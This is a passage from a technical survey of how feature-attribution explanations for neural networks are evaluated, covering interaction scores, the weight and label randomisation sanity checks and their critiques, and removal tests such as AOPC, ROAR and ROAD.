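| Random forest | 0.891 | 0.944 |
| XGBoost | 0.911 | 0.943 |
| Neural network | 0.856 | 0.948 |

Oh's method is thus slightly worse at finding pairs, as Oh concedes. The drop from the first row to the others may not come from errors in the explanations, because a fitted model can contain interactions that the true function lacks.

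The contribution is the labels. When the formula determined how x₁ acts, they were right 86 to 88 percent of the time, with 74 percent for redundant features and 76 percent for gated ones. A baseline that used only the first-order and pair scores of x₁ got 0 percent on both of these, but that was guaranteed because it had no rule for choosing between the redundant and gated labels. When Oh applied the same labelling idea to k-SII scores, accuracy was similar or slightly higher, at up to 91 percent. The gain comes from the comparison with the rest of the input, which users of existing interaction scores could adopt directly.

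Oh's paper also reports 95 percent agreement with "the generating logic". That figure compares labels on fitted models with labels that the same rules assign to the true function, so it measures stability, not correctness. Agreement depends on the smallest effect that counts as relevant, and falls to between 60 and 70 percent when this threshold is a tenth of the default.

On four real datasets, 45 to 57 percent of pairs of entries with nearly equal SHAP values had different labels. In a random forest that predicts medical insurance costs, smoking had a large effect by itself, but its interaction with the person's other features averaged +7,198 dollars for smokers with a body mass index of at least 30 (only seven people) and −8,804 dollars for smokers with a lower index.

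### Logical gates

Logical functions show clearly what first-order scores lose, because one can list every combination of inputs. In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) built 21 datasets from AND, OR and XOR gates, most with some inputs that never affect the label. They applied 14 explanation methods to convolutional networks and transformers, and based their main results on networks that classified everything correctly.

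Schwenke and Atzmueller counted a failure whenever a feature needed for the label scored no higher than the best-scoring irrelevant one. Averaged over classes, Integrated Gradients failed least often, on 26 percent of inputs. KernelSHAP failed on 45 percent, and SHAP-IQ, which approximates Shapley interactions, failed on 52 percent after its output was reduced to one score per feature. All methods had trouble with XOR gates. Some of the scores counted as failures may still describe the network accurately. Schwenke and Atzmueller point out that irrelevant inputs can slightly shift the numerical output of a network with perfect accuracy, and a faithful method should reflect that.

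First-order and second-order scores were compared by using them as votes. In the first-order version, the score of each input value at each position was averaged for each class. The averages for an input were then added up, and the class with the highest total was compared with the network's prediction. The second-order version did the same with pairs of values.

| Method | Agreement, first order (%) | Agreement, second order (%) |
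|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 50.1 | 63.4 |
| KernelSHAP | 51.1 | 67.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 67.0 | 74.6 |
| Attention weights | 60.0 | 76.5 |
| SHAP-IQ | 52.9 | 60.5 |

All 14 methods did better at second order. But ten of them, including the first three in the table, produce no pair scores, so Schwenke and Atzmueller copied those methods' first-order scores into a square grid. The improvement must then come from averaging over pairs of input values, so that the vote can distinguish "both on" from "one on". SHAP-IQ, which does estimate interactions, scored lower than KernelSHAP did with copied scores. The experiment therefore supports looking at features jointly across a dataset, but not the claim that interaction scores explain a single prediction better. Pair scores also have a limit, since a gate that checks whether exactly one of n inputs is on requires scores of order n.

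### Readability and the baseline

Interaction scores can explain a puzzling attribution map. For the sentence "this movie was not bad", Janizek and colleagues found a positive interaction between "not" and "bad" in a transformer that classified it correctly, and mostly negative interactions in a simpler network that got it wrong. But a positive interaction does not always indicate positive sentiment. In "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie", they found that the four adjectives interact positively with one another. The output can hardly become more negative after the first adjective, so each further one lowers it less than it would alone.

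Tsang and colleagues asked 60 people to choose between LIME explanations with and without one interaction. For 65 percent of the 40 sentences, the majority preferred the version with the interaction. This is evidence that adding a single group of words makes an explanation more plausible to people, but it does not show that they understand a full table of pair scores or that such a table helps them predict the model's output.

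Interaction scores also depend on the baseline. For the product x₁x₂, the second difference is (x₁ − x′₁)(x₂ − x′₂). If the baseline is (2, 0) instead of (0, 0), the pair score at (1, 1) changes from 1 to −1, just as the Integrated Gradients score of x₁ changes from ½ to −½. Oh introduced labels without a sign partly for this reason, but they depend on the baseline too. With the baseline (0, 2), the label of x₁ changes from amplified to gated. For additive functions, however, the interaction score is zero with every baseline. A clearly non-zero score on the exact model therefore proves that the features interact somewhere in the range between the baseline and the input, but its size and sign apply only to that baseline and input.

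This justifies checking for interactions before reading a first-order map as a list of separate contributions. For an important pair, the four outputs used to compute the second difference are easier to interpret than any score derived from them, and they show what happens when either feature is missing. The number of outputs doubles with each added feature, so three features require eight and ten require 1,024.

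## Randomising the network or its labels

An explanation of a network's prediction should depend on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests of this that don't require a known correct explanation. One replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, and the other trains a new network on scrambled labels. If a method returns nearly the same explanation map for either of these networks as for the original, the map can hardly describe what the original network learned.

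### The two tests

The weight test has two versions. In cascading randomisation, the tester randomises the weights of the top layer, which computes the class scores, then also those of the layer below it, and so on until no learned weight remains. After each step, she recomputes the map for the same image and compares it with the original. In the layer-by-layer version, she randomises one layer at a time and keeps the learned weights in the others, which shows how much the map depends on each layer. Adebayo and colleagues drew the new weights from a normal distribution with the extreme values cut off, and got the same results with a uniform distribution.

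The label test compares two networks with the same architecture, one trained on the true labels and the other on shuffled labels, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 7. The second network is trained until it reproduces more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels. No rule connects the images with these labels, so the network can only memorise them, and on new images it does no better than guessing. Its maps should therefore differ from those of the first network. If a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same maps as one trained on the true diagnoses, the maps could not explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

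The main network was Inception v3, an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet, whose layers they randomised in 17 steps. They also trained a small convolutional network and a plain fully connected network on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing). The label test used only these two simpler datasets. Four measures of similarity accompanied the visual comparison:

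- Spearman rank correlation of the absolute scores, which compares how two maps order the pixels by strength and ignores the sign.
- Spearman rank correlation of the signed scores.
- SSIM, the structural similarity index, which compares average, spread and pattern within small windows of the two maps.
- HOG correlation, which compares the directions of the edges in each part of the two maps.

On all four measures, identical maps score 1 and unrelated maps score about 0. To calibrate the measures, Adebayo and colleagues compared the gradient maps of 50 images with pure noise, and every average similarity was within 0.002 of zero.

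### Which maps changed

The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the weights were randomised, so Adebayo and colleagues count both methods as passing. The Guided Backpropagation maps did not change on any network or dataset, however many layers were randomised. Neither did those from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the Guided Backpropagation map. For a network that estimates a child's age from a bone X-ray, Guided Backpropagation produced virtually indistinguishable maps with trained weights and with completely random ones.

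The label test gave a similar but less stark result. The gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. The Guided Backpropagation map also changed visibly but still gave positive scores to most of the digit, so a viewer could easily mistake it for a sensible explanation.

Grad-CAM passed, but its SSIM scores on Inception v3 stayed as high as those of Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, the two methods that failed. A tester using only SSIM would have rejected all three. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) accepts that SmoothGrad passed, but notes that its map turns into something like a noisy edge detector, rather than pure noise, as the weights become random.

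### Why Integrated Gradients looks unchanged

Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients had mixed results. Their maps for a photograph of a junco still showed the bird's outline after several blocks of the network were randomised, and the rank correlation of the absolute scores stayed high. But the correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

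The reason is that both methods multiply by the input. On a linear model with a zero baseline they return w ⊙ x. (The 2018 paper prints an extra factor of ½ for Integrated Gradients.) Take five pixels with brightness (0, 0, 1, 3, 9). Suppose the trained weights of the last three are (1, −1, 1) and the random ones are (−1, 1, 1). The two maps are then

(0, 0, 1, −3, 9) and (0, 0, −1, 3, 9)

The rank correlation of the signed scores is only 0.05, but the absolute scores are identical, so two heatmaps of absolute values would be identical too. Adebayo and colleagues checked this explanation by multiplying the same image by two unrelated random vectors. The structure of the image dominated both products, especially when much of the image was zero.

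Sundararajan and Taly (2018) had already objected to ignoring the signs in *A Note About*, their reply to an earlier workshop paper. That paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), was also by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, who claimed more broadly that networks with random weights and networks with learned weights produce similar explanations, both visually and numerically. Sundararajan and Taly's reply covered only Integrated Gradients on MNIST.

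Sundararajan and Taly found a second cause besides the missing signs. Nearly 80 percent of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, like the baseline, and Integrated Gradients gives such pixels a score of zero whatever the network computes. Shared zeros inflate a rank correlation, which is more than 0.8 even for two random positive vectors if half of their entries are zero in the same places. When they left out the black pixels, the correlation of the absolute scores dropped to about 0.4 once the output layer was random. This remaining correlation comes from multiplying by the image, because an image multiplied by two unrelated random vectors gives an average correlation of 0.424. With signed scores, the correlation fell to zero even with the black pixels included.

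Adebayo and colleagues responded to the objection in their full paper by reporting signed correlations beside the absolute ones, and they kept their warning about visual inspection. The two sides therefore agree that Integrated Gradients depends on the weights and that the usual heatmap hides this. They disagree about how much of the problem lies in the method. Sundararajan and Taly blame the display and suggest showing positive and negative scores in separate channels. They also point out that a random network's scores add up to nearly zero, because completeness ties their sum to the output, and that rescaling a heatmap to its own minimum and maximum hides this too. They do not claim to have shown that the method is trustworthy, and they leave open how people would interpret the improved heatmaps.

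### The comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector is a classical image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model or training data. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with explanation maps for the same photographs and found that some were strikingly similar. The closest matches came from Guided Backpropagation and its variants, which also failed the weight test. Such maps look convincing because edges often lie on the object that the network names.

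They explain how a network with random weights can produce such a picture by means of a network with one convolutional layer. It slides a single filter of 3 by 3 weights over the image, applies a ReLU at every position and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel is

∂f/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖ Σₘ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₘ · wₖₘ

with k and m running from −1 to 1. The number a is 1 where the ReLU is on and 0 where it is off. The gradient therefore depends only on which of the nine nearby ReLUs are on.

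A single row of pixels is enough to see the effect. Let the filter compute ReLU(−xᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ + xᵢ₊₁) at each position i, and let the brightness drop from 5 to 1 in the middle of the row:

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The row continues at the same brightness on both sides. Only the ReLU at pixel 5 is off, since −5 + 1 + 1 is negative, and the gradient differs from 1 only at the three pixels that feed into it. Another random filter would give other numbers, but the gradient would still be constant within each flat stretch. The convolution and the ReLU produce the edge without any training. Adebayo and colleagues suggest, without proof, that something similar may happen in a stack of many such layers.

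A map that looks like an edge detector's output is weak evidence on its own against the method that produced it, because a trained network may respond to edges and a faithful map would then show them. The evidence against Guided Backpropagation is that its maps still showed edges when the network had learned nothing.

### What a failure and a pass prove

If a map fails the weight test, it is insensitive to the learned weights, at least for the networks and images tested, so it cannot help anyone find a fault in those weights. If it fails the label test, it is likewise insensitive to the relation between images and labels. Adebayo and colleagues allow that a map that fails may still carry information about the architecture, but that is not enough for debugging a trained network.

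Passing the check proves much less than failing it. A method that returned new random numbers for every network would pass with nearly perfect scores, and so would one that mistakenly returned the gradient of the wrong class. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* calls the check a necessary condition that even the most naive method should satisfy. Adebayo and colleagues present their tests as checks to run before using a method.

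Concluding that a method is unfaithful because it fails the test also relies on an unstated assumption that the correct explanation for the randomised network would differ from the one for the original. If two networks respond to the same parts of an image, a faithful method should return similar maps for both. Most later critics dispute this assumption.

### Tasks on which Guided Backpropagation passes

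An MNIST image contains a single digit on a black background. A trained network must use the digit, and a random network has nothing else to respond to, so a map that highlights the digit could be right for both networks. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that ImageNet photographs may pose the same problem, because they tend to show one centred object.

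They put the point in the language of causal inference. The task influences which network training produces, and it also influences which images the tester feeds in. It therefore confounds the effect of the network on the map. To remove the confounding, one has to compare maps within each task t and then average over tasks:

Λ(x) = Σₜ [e(x; fₜ) − e(x; f′)] · Pr(t | x)

Here fₜ is a network trained on task t, f′ is a random network, and the last factor is the probability of the task given the image. Adebayo and colleagues used only natural tasks. Yona and Greenfeld added artificial ones in which the trained network had to attend to something that a random network would not single out:

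- They deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to tell cut digits from whole ones. On whole digits, its Guided Backpropagation maps clearly differed from those of a random network.
- They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to identify the addition and another to read the digit, both to 99 percent accuracy. For each network, both Guided Backpropagation and the gradient highlighted the object that determined its answer.
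- They put two small ImageNet pictures together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and let one of them determine the label. A network fine-tuned to about 77 percent accuracy gave positive scores only to the relevant picture, while the random network and one without fine-tuning gave them to both.

These results refute the general claim that Guided Backpropagation is independent of the model, but they do not justify using it to explain an ordinary ImageNet classifier, where it gave the same picture for a network with random weights. The modified check is easier to pass than the original because Λ can be non-zero even if the maps differ on only one task. Another weakness is that the evidence consists of example maps judged by eye.

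Yona and Greenfeld accept that an explanation must depend on the model, but they doubt that this condition is strong enough for choosing between methods, because the gradient and Guided Backpropagation both pass the modified check.

The result of the weight test depends on the network as well as the task. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) ran the test on three networks that find objects in a photograph and draw boxes around them. They used six visual criteria to score how the maps changed, with 7 as the best total.

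| Detector | Guided Backpropagation | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

Adding SmoothGrad to either method left every score the same. Padmanabhan and colleagues infer that how well a detector can be explained depends more on the detector than on the explanation method, and they call EfficientDet-D0 the most interpretable of the three. The scores do not support calling it the most interpretable, since a map can change a great deal without being correct. EfficientDet-D0 also contains no ReLUs, so the special rule of Guided Backpropagation never applies. The method then computes just the gradient, which passes elsewhere too, and this is a simpler explanation for its high score.

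Randomising the weights of Faster R-CNN produced a checkerboard pattern in the maps. The pattern raised the measured similarity (SSIM) and so worsened Guided Backpropagation's score, even though the centre of the pattern had moved across the image.

### Noise, surviving activations and the conflict with occlusion

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) start from a contradiction between two tests. In an occlusion test, they replaced the highest-scoring patches of 1,000 ImageNet images with blurred copies and measured how far the prediction fell. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. But in the weight randomisation test with SSIM, Guided Backpropagation did worse than those three.

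They trace part of the conflict to SSIM. For two maps A and B, the score of a window is

SSIM = [(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] · [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

where μ is the average, σ² the variance, σ_AB the covariance of the two maps, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. Binder and colleagues prove that, for given averages and non-negative covariance, the expected size of the score is smallest when the covariance is zero. Noise has zero covariance with everything. Suppose both variances are 1 and C₂ is 0.01. If a clean map keeps a covariance of 0.5 after randomisation, the second factor is 0.50, but for two maps of independent noise it is 0.005. By the rules of the test, the noise is a hundred times better.

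The gradients of deep ReLU networks fluctuate so much between neighbouring inputs that they statistically resemble noise. Some of the gradient's good score in randomisation tests may come from this resemblance rather than from sensitivity to what the network learned. The problem was already present in the calibration by Adebayo and colleagues, where comparisons with pure noise produced similarities low enough to count as an ideal result.

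Even a faithful map should keep some of its structure during cascading randomisation from the top, because the lower layers keep their learned weights for most of the procedure. The network can be written as g(φ(x)), where φ is the part still intact and g is the random part above it. If φ does not respond to a pixel, no choice of g can make the output respond to it, so a faithful method must give that pixel a score near zero both before and after randomisation. When Binder and colleagues randomised everything above layer 12 of VGG-16, the LRP maps still showed facial features, a hat and the outline of a fish, and still omitted the surface of a lake.

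Strong activations in φ also tend to stay influential. Take two groups of inputs to a random neuron, with every activation in the strong group at least K times as large as any in the weak group. Given that the strong group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the weak group contributes at least as much is no more than

½ − (1/π) · arctan(K/γ), with γ = √(size of the weak group / size of the strong group)

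This is about 3 percent for groups of equal size and K = 10, and rises to 25 percent if the weak group has 100 times as many members. The theorem covers only a single neuron, so the evidence that it extends to whole networks comes from the pictures.

Some architectures preserve even more. A ResNet has skip connections, which carry the output of one layer past the next and add it back in. Randomising a single layer then leaves one part of the computation untouched:

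f(x) ≈ A(x; random weights) + B(x)

In a ResNet-34, the class scores before and after such a change were clearly correlated. The LRP map also hardly changed, because the part that passed through the skip connection stayed the same. A method that returned an entirely different map would have done better on the test but described the network less faithfully.

These arguments limit how much change one should demand, but a method whose maps never change still fails the test. Once every layer is random, no learned φ remains, yet the X-ray maps from Guided Backpropagation were still indistinguishable from the originals. Binder and colleagues accept the principle behind the test, but they want it used only to establish whether randomisation has any effect on the explanation, not to rank methods that pass.

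The conflict with occlusion does not prove that either test is wrong. Blurring a patch removes mainly its edges and texture, which most image classifiers need. A method that marked edges without using the network could therefore choose patches whose blurring damages the prediction, yet still fail the weight test. Binder and colleagues concede that occlusion is imperfect, because the altered images are partly implausible, but they prefer it because it tests the trained network that someone will use.

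### The smooth and efficient versions

Hedström, Weber and colleagues tried to fix the weight test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). Both of their variants avoid the top-down order, either by randomising from the bottom layer upwards or by using only the completely random network. A workshop version appeared as *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023).

The smooth version removes noise before comparing the maps. It adds small random disturbances ηᵢ to the image, averages the N resulting maps for each network, and then measures their similarity ρ:

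q = ρ( (1/N) Σᵢ e(x + ηᵢ; f), (1/N) Σᵢ e(x + ηᵢ; f̂) )

where f̂ is the randomised network. Lower is better, as in the original test. With N = 50, the SSIM scores of the gradient and SmoothGrad rose strongly, while those of Guided Backpropagation and one version of LRP barely moved. This supports the claim that noise had flattered the gradient methods. But the largest gap between methods only shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so noise of this kind accounts for a small part of the differences.

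Averaging turns the gradient method into SmoothGrad, so the result no longer describes the plain gradient. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that the variant blurs the distinction between the two, and that noise may be a real property of a method, in which case a tester should not remove it.

The efficient version compares no maps at all. It sorts the scores of a map into B bins by size, takes the share p_b of the scores in each bin, and computes the entropy, a measure of how evenly the scores are spread:

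ξ(e) = −Σ_b p_b · log p_b

The result of the test is the relative rise in entropy when the whole network becomes random:

q = [ξ(ê) − ξ(e)] / ξ(e)

Here ê is the map for the random network. If 70 percent of the scores of the original map fall into one bin and 10 percent into each of three others, the entropy is 0.94. If randomisation spreads the scores evenly over the four bins, the entropy rises to 1.39, and q is 0.47. A positive q counts in the method's favour, on the reasoning that the map for a random network should contain no information. The test needs only two maps per image. A method that returns noise gets a low q because the entropy of its maps is already high before randomisation.

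This design is weak because entropy ignores where the scores are. If randomisation moved a single bright spot from one corner of the map to the opposite corner, the bins would contain the same shares and q would be 0, although the explanation had changed completely. The efficient version therefore measures something other than sensitivity to the weights, which may be one reason its rankings differ so much from the original test's. It placed Guided Backpropagation above the gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the best-known result of the original 2018 test. Random scores, included as a control, ranked lower than in the original test, but in some settings they still narrowly beat SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM or a version of LRP.

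Hedström and colleagues also assessed the reliability of the three versions of the test. A reliable test should give nearly the same scores and rankings after a slight disturbance of the inputs or weights, and different ones after a severe disturbance. They combined these requirements into a score between 0 and 1 for 16 combinations of dataset, network and group of explanation methods. The original version never scored highest, but the improvement over it was small. The averages over the 16 combinations were 0.65 for the efficient version, 0.62 for the smooth one and 0.61 for the original, and on ResNet-18 the efficient version was on average no better than the original. Reliability in this sense does not show that a test measures faithfulness.

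The explanations from every method they examined changed to some degree when the network was randomised, so all the methods, including Guided Backpropagation, pass the yes-or-no standard that Binder and colleagues recommend. A stricter test would need a threshold for how much change is enough, and none of these papers derives one.

### How researchers use the tests

Many researchers run the weight test on their own new method and cite the result in its favour. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) trained models to mask the important parts of an image. It reports that the masks become less similar as more layers are randomised, "passing the test", and supports this with a removal test.

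*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) also applies the 2018 procedure, randomising HiT, an image classifier designed to be interpretable patch by patch, from the top layer downwards. It compares the maps by rank correlation and Pearson correlation. Randomising all blocks altered the maps considerably. At the classification layer, the rank correlation fell more steeply than the Pearson correlation, so the apparent size of the effect again depended on the measure. The maps therefore depend on HiT's weights, but this is no reason to prefer them to another method's maps that also change.

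Text classifiers can undergo the same tests. Binder and colleagues cite a 2021 study of images and text by Kokhlikyan and colleagues, which found that the same explanation method can perform very differently across models and tasks. Passing on an image classifier therefore doesn't show that a method would pass on a language model. Transformers, the architecture of most language models and many recent image classifiers, also have a skip connection around each attention and feed-forward step. If the argument about ResNets applies to them, randomising one block should leave part of a faithful map intact, so a clear result requires randomising the whole network.

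## Removing the features an explanation ranks highest

A map can depend on the network's weights and still highlight the wrong pixels, so removal tests check the ranking of features. If the highest-scoring features drive the prediction, deleting them should damage it more than deleting other features.

### Pixel flipping and the area over the curve

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, set out the usual procedure, which they call region perturbation. It generalises pixel flipping, an earlier test that inverted single pixels of black-and-white images. The tester divides an image into small regions and sorts them by their scores in the explanation map, from r₁, the highest, to r_L. Then she destroys them one after another:

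x⁽⁰⁾ = x, x⁽ᵏ⁾ = g(x⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾, rₖ)

The function g overwrites region rₖ with random colours. After each step she runs the network again and records its score for the class it originally predicted. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) condenses the results into one number, which she averages over many images:

AOPC = [1/(L + 1)] · Σₖ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)], with k from 0 to L

Suppose an image has four regions and the network's score is 0.9. Destroying region A lowers the score by 0.5, B by 0.3, C by 0.1 and D not at all. One explanation ranks the regions A, B, C, D, and another ranks them C, A, D, B.

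| Order of removal | Start | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.62 |
| C, A, D, B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Random, on average | 0.9 | 0.675 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0 | 0.45 |

The first explanation performs better, and the other is slightly worse than guessing. Only the order of the scores matters, so a map that scored A slightly above B would do as well as one that gave A ten times B's score.

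The tester can also remove the lowest-ranked regions first, and with a good map the score then stays high for as long as possible. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko proposed a similar pair of curves in 2018. Their deletion curve tracks the score as the highest-ranked pixels are removed, and their insertion curve tracks it as the same pixels are added back to an empty or blurred image. The two curves can lead to different conclusions about a map when features act jointly. If either of two features is enough for the prediction, inserting one restores the full score, but the score doesn't fall until both are deleted.

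Samek and colleagues compared LRP, DeConvNet and the size of the gradient on 5,040 images from each of three datasets. In each image they replaced 100 regions of 9 by 9 pixels, about 16 percent of the image, with random colours, and they repeated this ten times with new colours. LRP had the largest area over the perturbation curve on every dataset, followed by DeConvNet. (Kindermans and colleagues later tested PatternAttribution in much the same way.) For a network trained on the MIT Places collection of scenes, the gradient started out clearly better than a random order on test images from that collection, but did worse than random on images from SUN397, another collection. Samek and colleagues suggest that the SUN397 images were too unlike the training data for the gradient to be meaningful.

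### Lost information or an unfamiliar image

Every image that a removal test produces contains squares of random colour, which no training photograph does. The score may fall because the network has lost the information it used, or because the image is unlike those it was trained on. In the second case, a good result shows only that the explanation finds the places where damage lowers the score most.

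Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much accuracy a network can lose because altered images are unfamiliar to it. When they replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour, a trained network's accuracy fell from 76.68 to 0.5 percent. A new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53 percent. Only about 13 of the 76 lost percentage points therefore reflect information that was no longer available to a network used to such images.

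This makes plain removal tests hard to interpret. A drop in the score shows that the network responds to the damage, but not what it relied on in the intact photograph. The same problem affects the occlusion test by Binder and colleagues, whose results favoured Guided Backpropagation and so conflicted with those from weight randomisation.

### Remove and retrain

The solution of Hooker and colleagues is to train a new network on the damaged images. They call the test ROAR, for RemOve And Retrain:

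1. Compute an explanation map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the top t percent of the pixels with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network from random weights on the damaged training images, and measure its accuracy on the damaged test images.

The lower the accuracy, the better the explanation method. The experiments used a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Food 101 (pictures of dishes) and Birdsnap (bird species), with t at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Testing 18 methods, both this way and by keeping the top pixels and removing the rest, required 540 modified datasets. Five networks were trained on each, for a total of 2,700. The table gives the accuracies in percent after removing 90 percent of the pixels. The last two methods in it average or compare gradients of noisy copies of the image.

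| Ranking | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact images) | 76.68 | 84.54 | 66.65 |
| Random | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| Edge detector | 65.94 | 69.58 | 44.33 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 80.87 | 60.30 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 70.38 | 75.69 | 59.76 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 | 8.34 | 12.40 |
| VarGrad | 10.41 | 15.69 | 9.23 |

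The gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than both random pixel selection and an edge detector that never uses the network. Hooker and colleagues write that this held at every removal fraction, but their results include small exceptions. For example, with 10 percent of pixels removed on Birdsnap, accuracy was 58.47 for Guided Backpropagation and 60.11 for random removal.

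Ordinary SmoothGrad did worst of all on Food 101 and Birdsnap, where networks trained without its top 90 percent of pixels still reached 83.14 and 65.02 percent. The two successful methods change only how it combines the m noisy gradients gₖ:

SmoothGrad-Squared: e(x) = (1/m) Σₖ gₖ²

VarGrad: e(x) = (1/m) Σₖ gₖ² − [(1/m) Σₖ gₖ]²

The results are similar because the subtracted term is usually small. Hooker and colleagues noticed that both methods tend to remove whole objects, while the others remove scattered pixels. They could not explain why the difference in accuracy was so large.

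### What retraining measures

ROAR's final step tests a retrained network rather than the one that produced the maps. *GANMEX* (2020) objects that ROAR therefore indicates how well a method finds the key features of the dataset, not of a particular model. For the classifier that recognises wolves by the snow, a faithful map highlights the snow. ROAR deletes the snow, and the retrained network learns to recognise the animal instead, so accuracy stays high and the faithful map fails the test.

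Hooker and colleagues reply that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely also informative to the original model. That is plausible for a network without a strong shortcut. The reply does not cover the case where accuracy does not drop. The map may then be wrong, or it may accurately describe a network that ignored some of the available information.

Their artificial dataset illustrates the problem, although they present it as support for ROAR. Each example has 16 features,

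x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10

and the label depends on whether z is positive. Only the first four entries of a are non-zero, so only four features are informative. The number η is noise that all the features share, and ε is separate noise for each. Hooker and colleagues call a ranking that puts the 12 other features first the worst possible one. When they removed features in that order without retraining, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, it did not fall until the 12 features were gone.

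But the model can use those 12 features, which are suppressor variables, to cancel η, so deleting them worsens the original model's performance. Here plain removal reflects the model ground truth, while ROAR reflects the data ground truth.

Redundancy is a further difficulty, because if two regions carry the same information, the new network still has one after the other is deleted, and accuracy need not fall until both are gone. The 63.53 percent accuracy with a tenth of the pixels shows that photographs are highly redundant. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, removing pixels as ranked by Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation or DeepSHAP (a fast approximation of Shapley values) made no difference to accuracy until 70 percent were gone.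 Hooker and colleagues recommend testing the removal of several fractions of the pixels, because a sudden drop in accuracy shows when the last copy of some information disappears. This helps to detect redundancy, but it does not give credit to a map that correctly identifies one of two copies.

ROAR also requires a lot of computation. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) applied it to eight methods at five removal levels with three repetitions, which takes 120 training runs, but did not do the same on ImageNet because the runs would have been too computationally demanding.

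### Class information in the shape of the mask

A retrained network can learn from the positions of the removed pixels. Suppose it has to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A perfect map marks the object, and the tester paints the object grey. The grey patch still shows which side the object was on. The retrained network learns to look for grey and reaches 100 percent accuracy, so the perfect map gets the worst possible result.

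Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, describe this leak with mutual information, I(A; B), which measures in bits how much one variable reveals about another. Let C be the class, M the mask of removed pixels and x′ the damaged image. Then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side limits the accuracy that a retrained network can reach. A fair test would measure only the first term on the right, the class information in the remaining pixels. In the example this is 0, because the background contains no information about the class. The class can be determined completely from the mask, so I(M; C) is 1 bit. The last term is 0 because the grey patch shows exactly which pixels were masked. The total is therefore 1 bit, all of it from the mask. If the filling made the mask invisible, the last term would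 be 1 bit and the total 0.

The leak is large on real images. Rong and colleagues trained a network on masks from CIFAR-10 without any pixel values. It reached almost 80 percent accuracy with masks from one variant of Integrated Gradients, compared with 85 percent for a network trained on the full images. Another small network identified the pixels with the filling colour almost without error.

Their alternative, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), hides the mask. It estimates each missing pixel from its eight neighbours:

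pixel = (sum of the 4 direct neighbours)/6 + (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours)/12

If the direct neighbours all have brightness 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the estimate is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. When neighbouring pixels are missing too, their equations share unknowns and the software solves them together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network cannot detect the filled pixels by their exact linear relation to their neighbours.

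The paper that introduced ROAD evaluates it by ranking eight explanation methods on CIFAR-10 under different versions of the removal test. The methods are Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, each by itself and in three SmoothGrad-type variants. The table shows the rank correlation between two versions, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation.

| Versions compared | Fixed colour | Estimated pixels |
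|---|---|---|
| Highest first and lowest first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Highest first and lowest first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, highest first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, lowest first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

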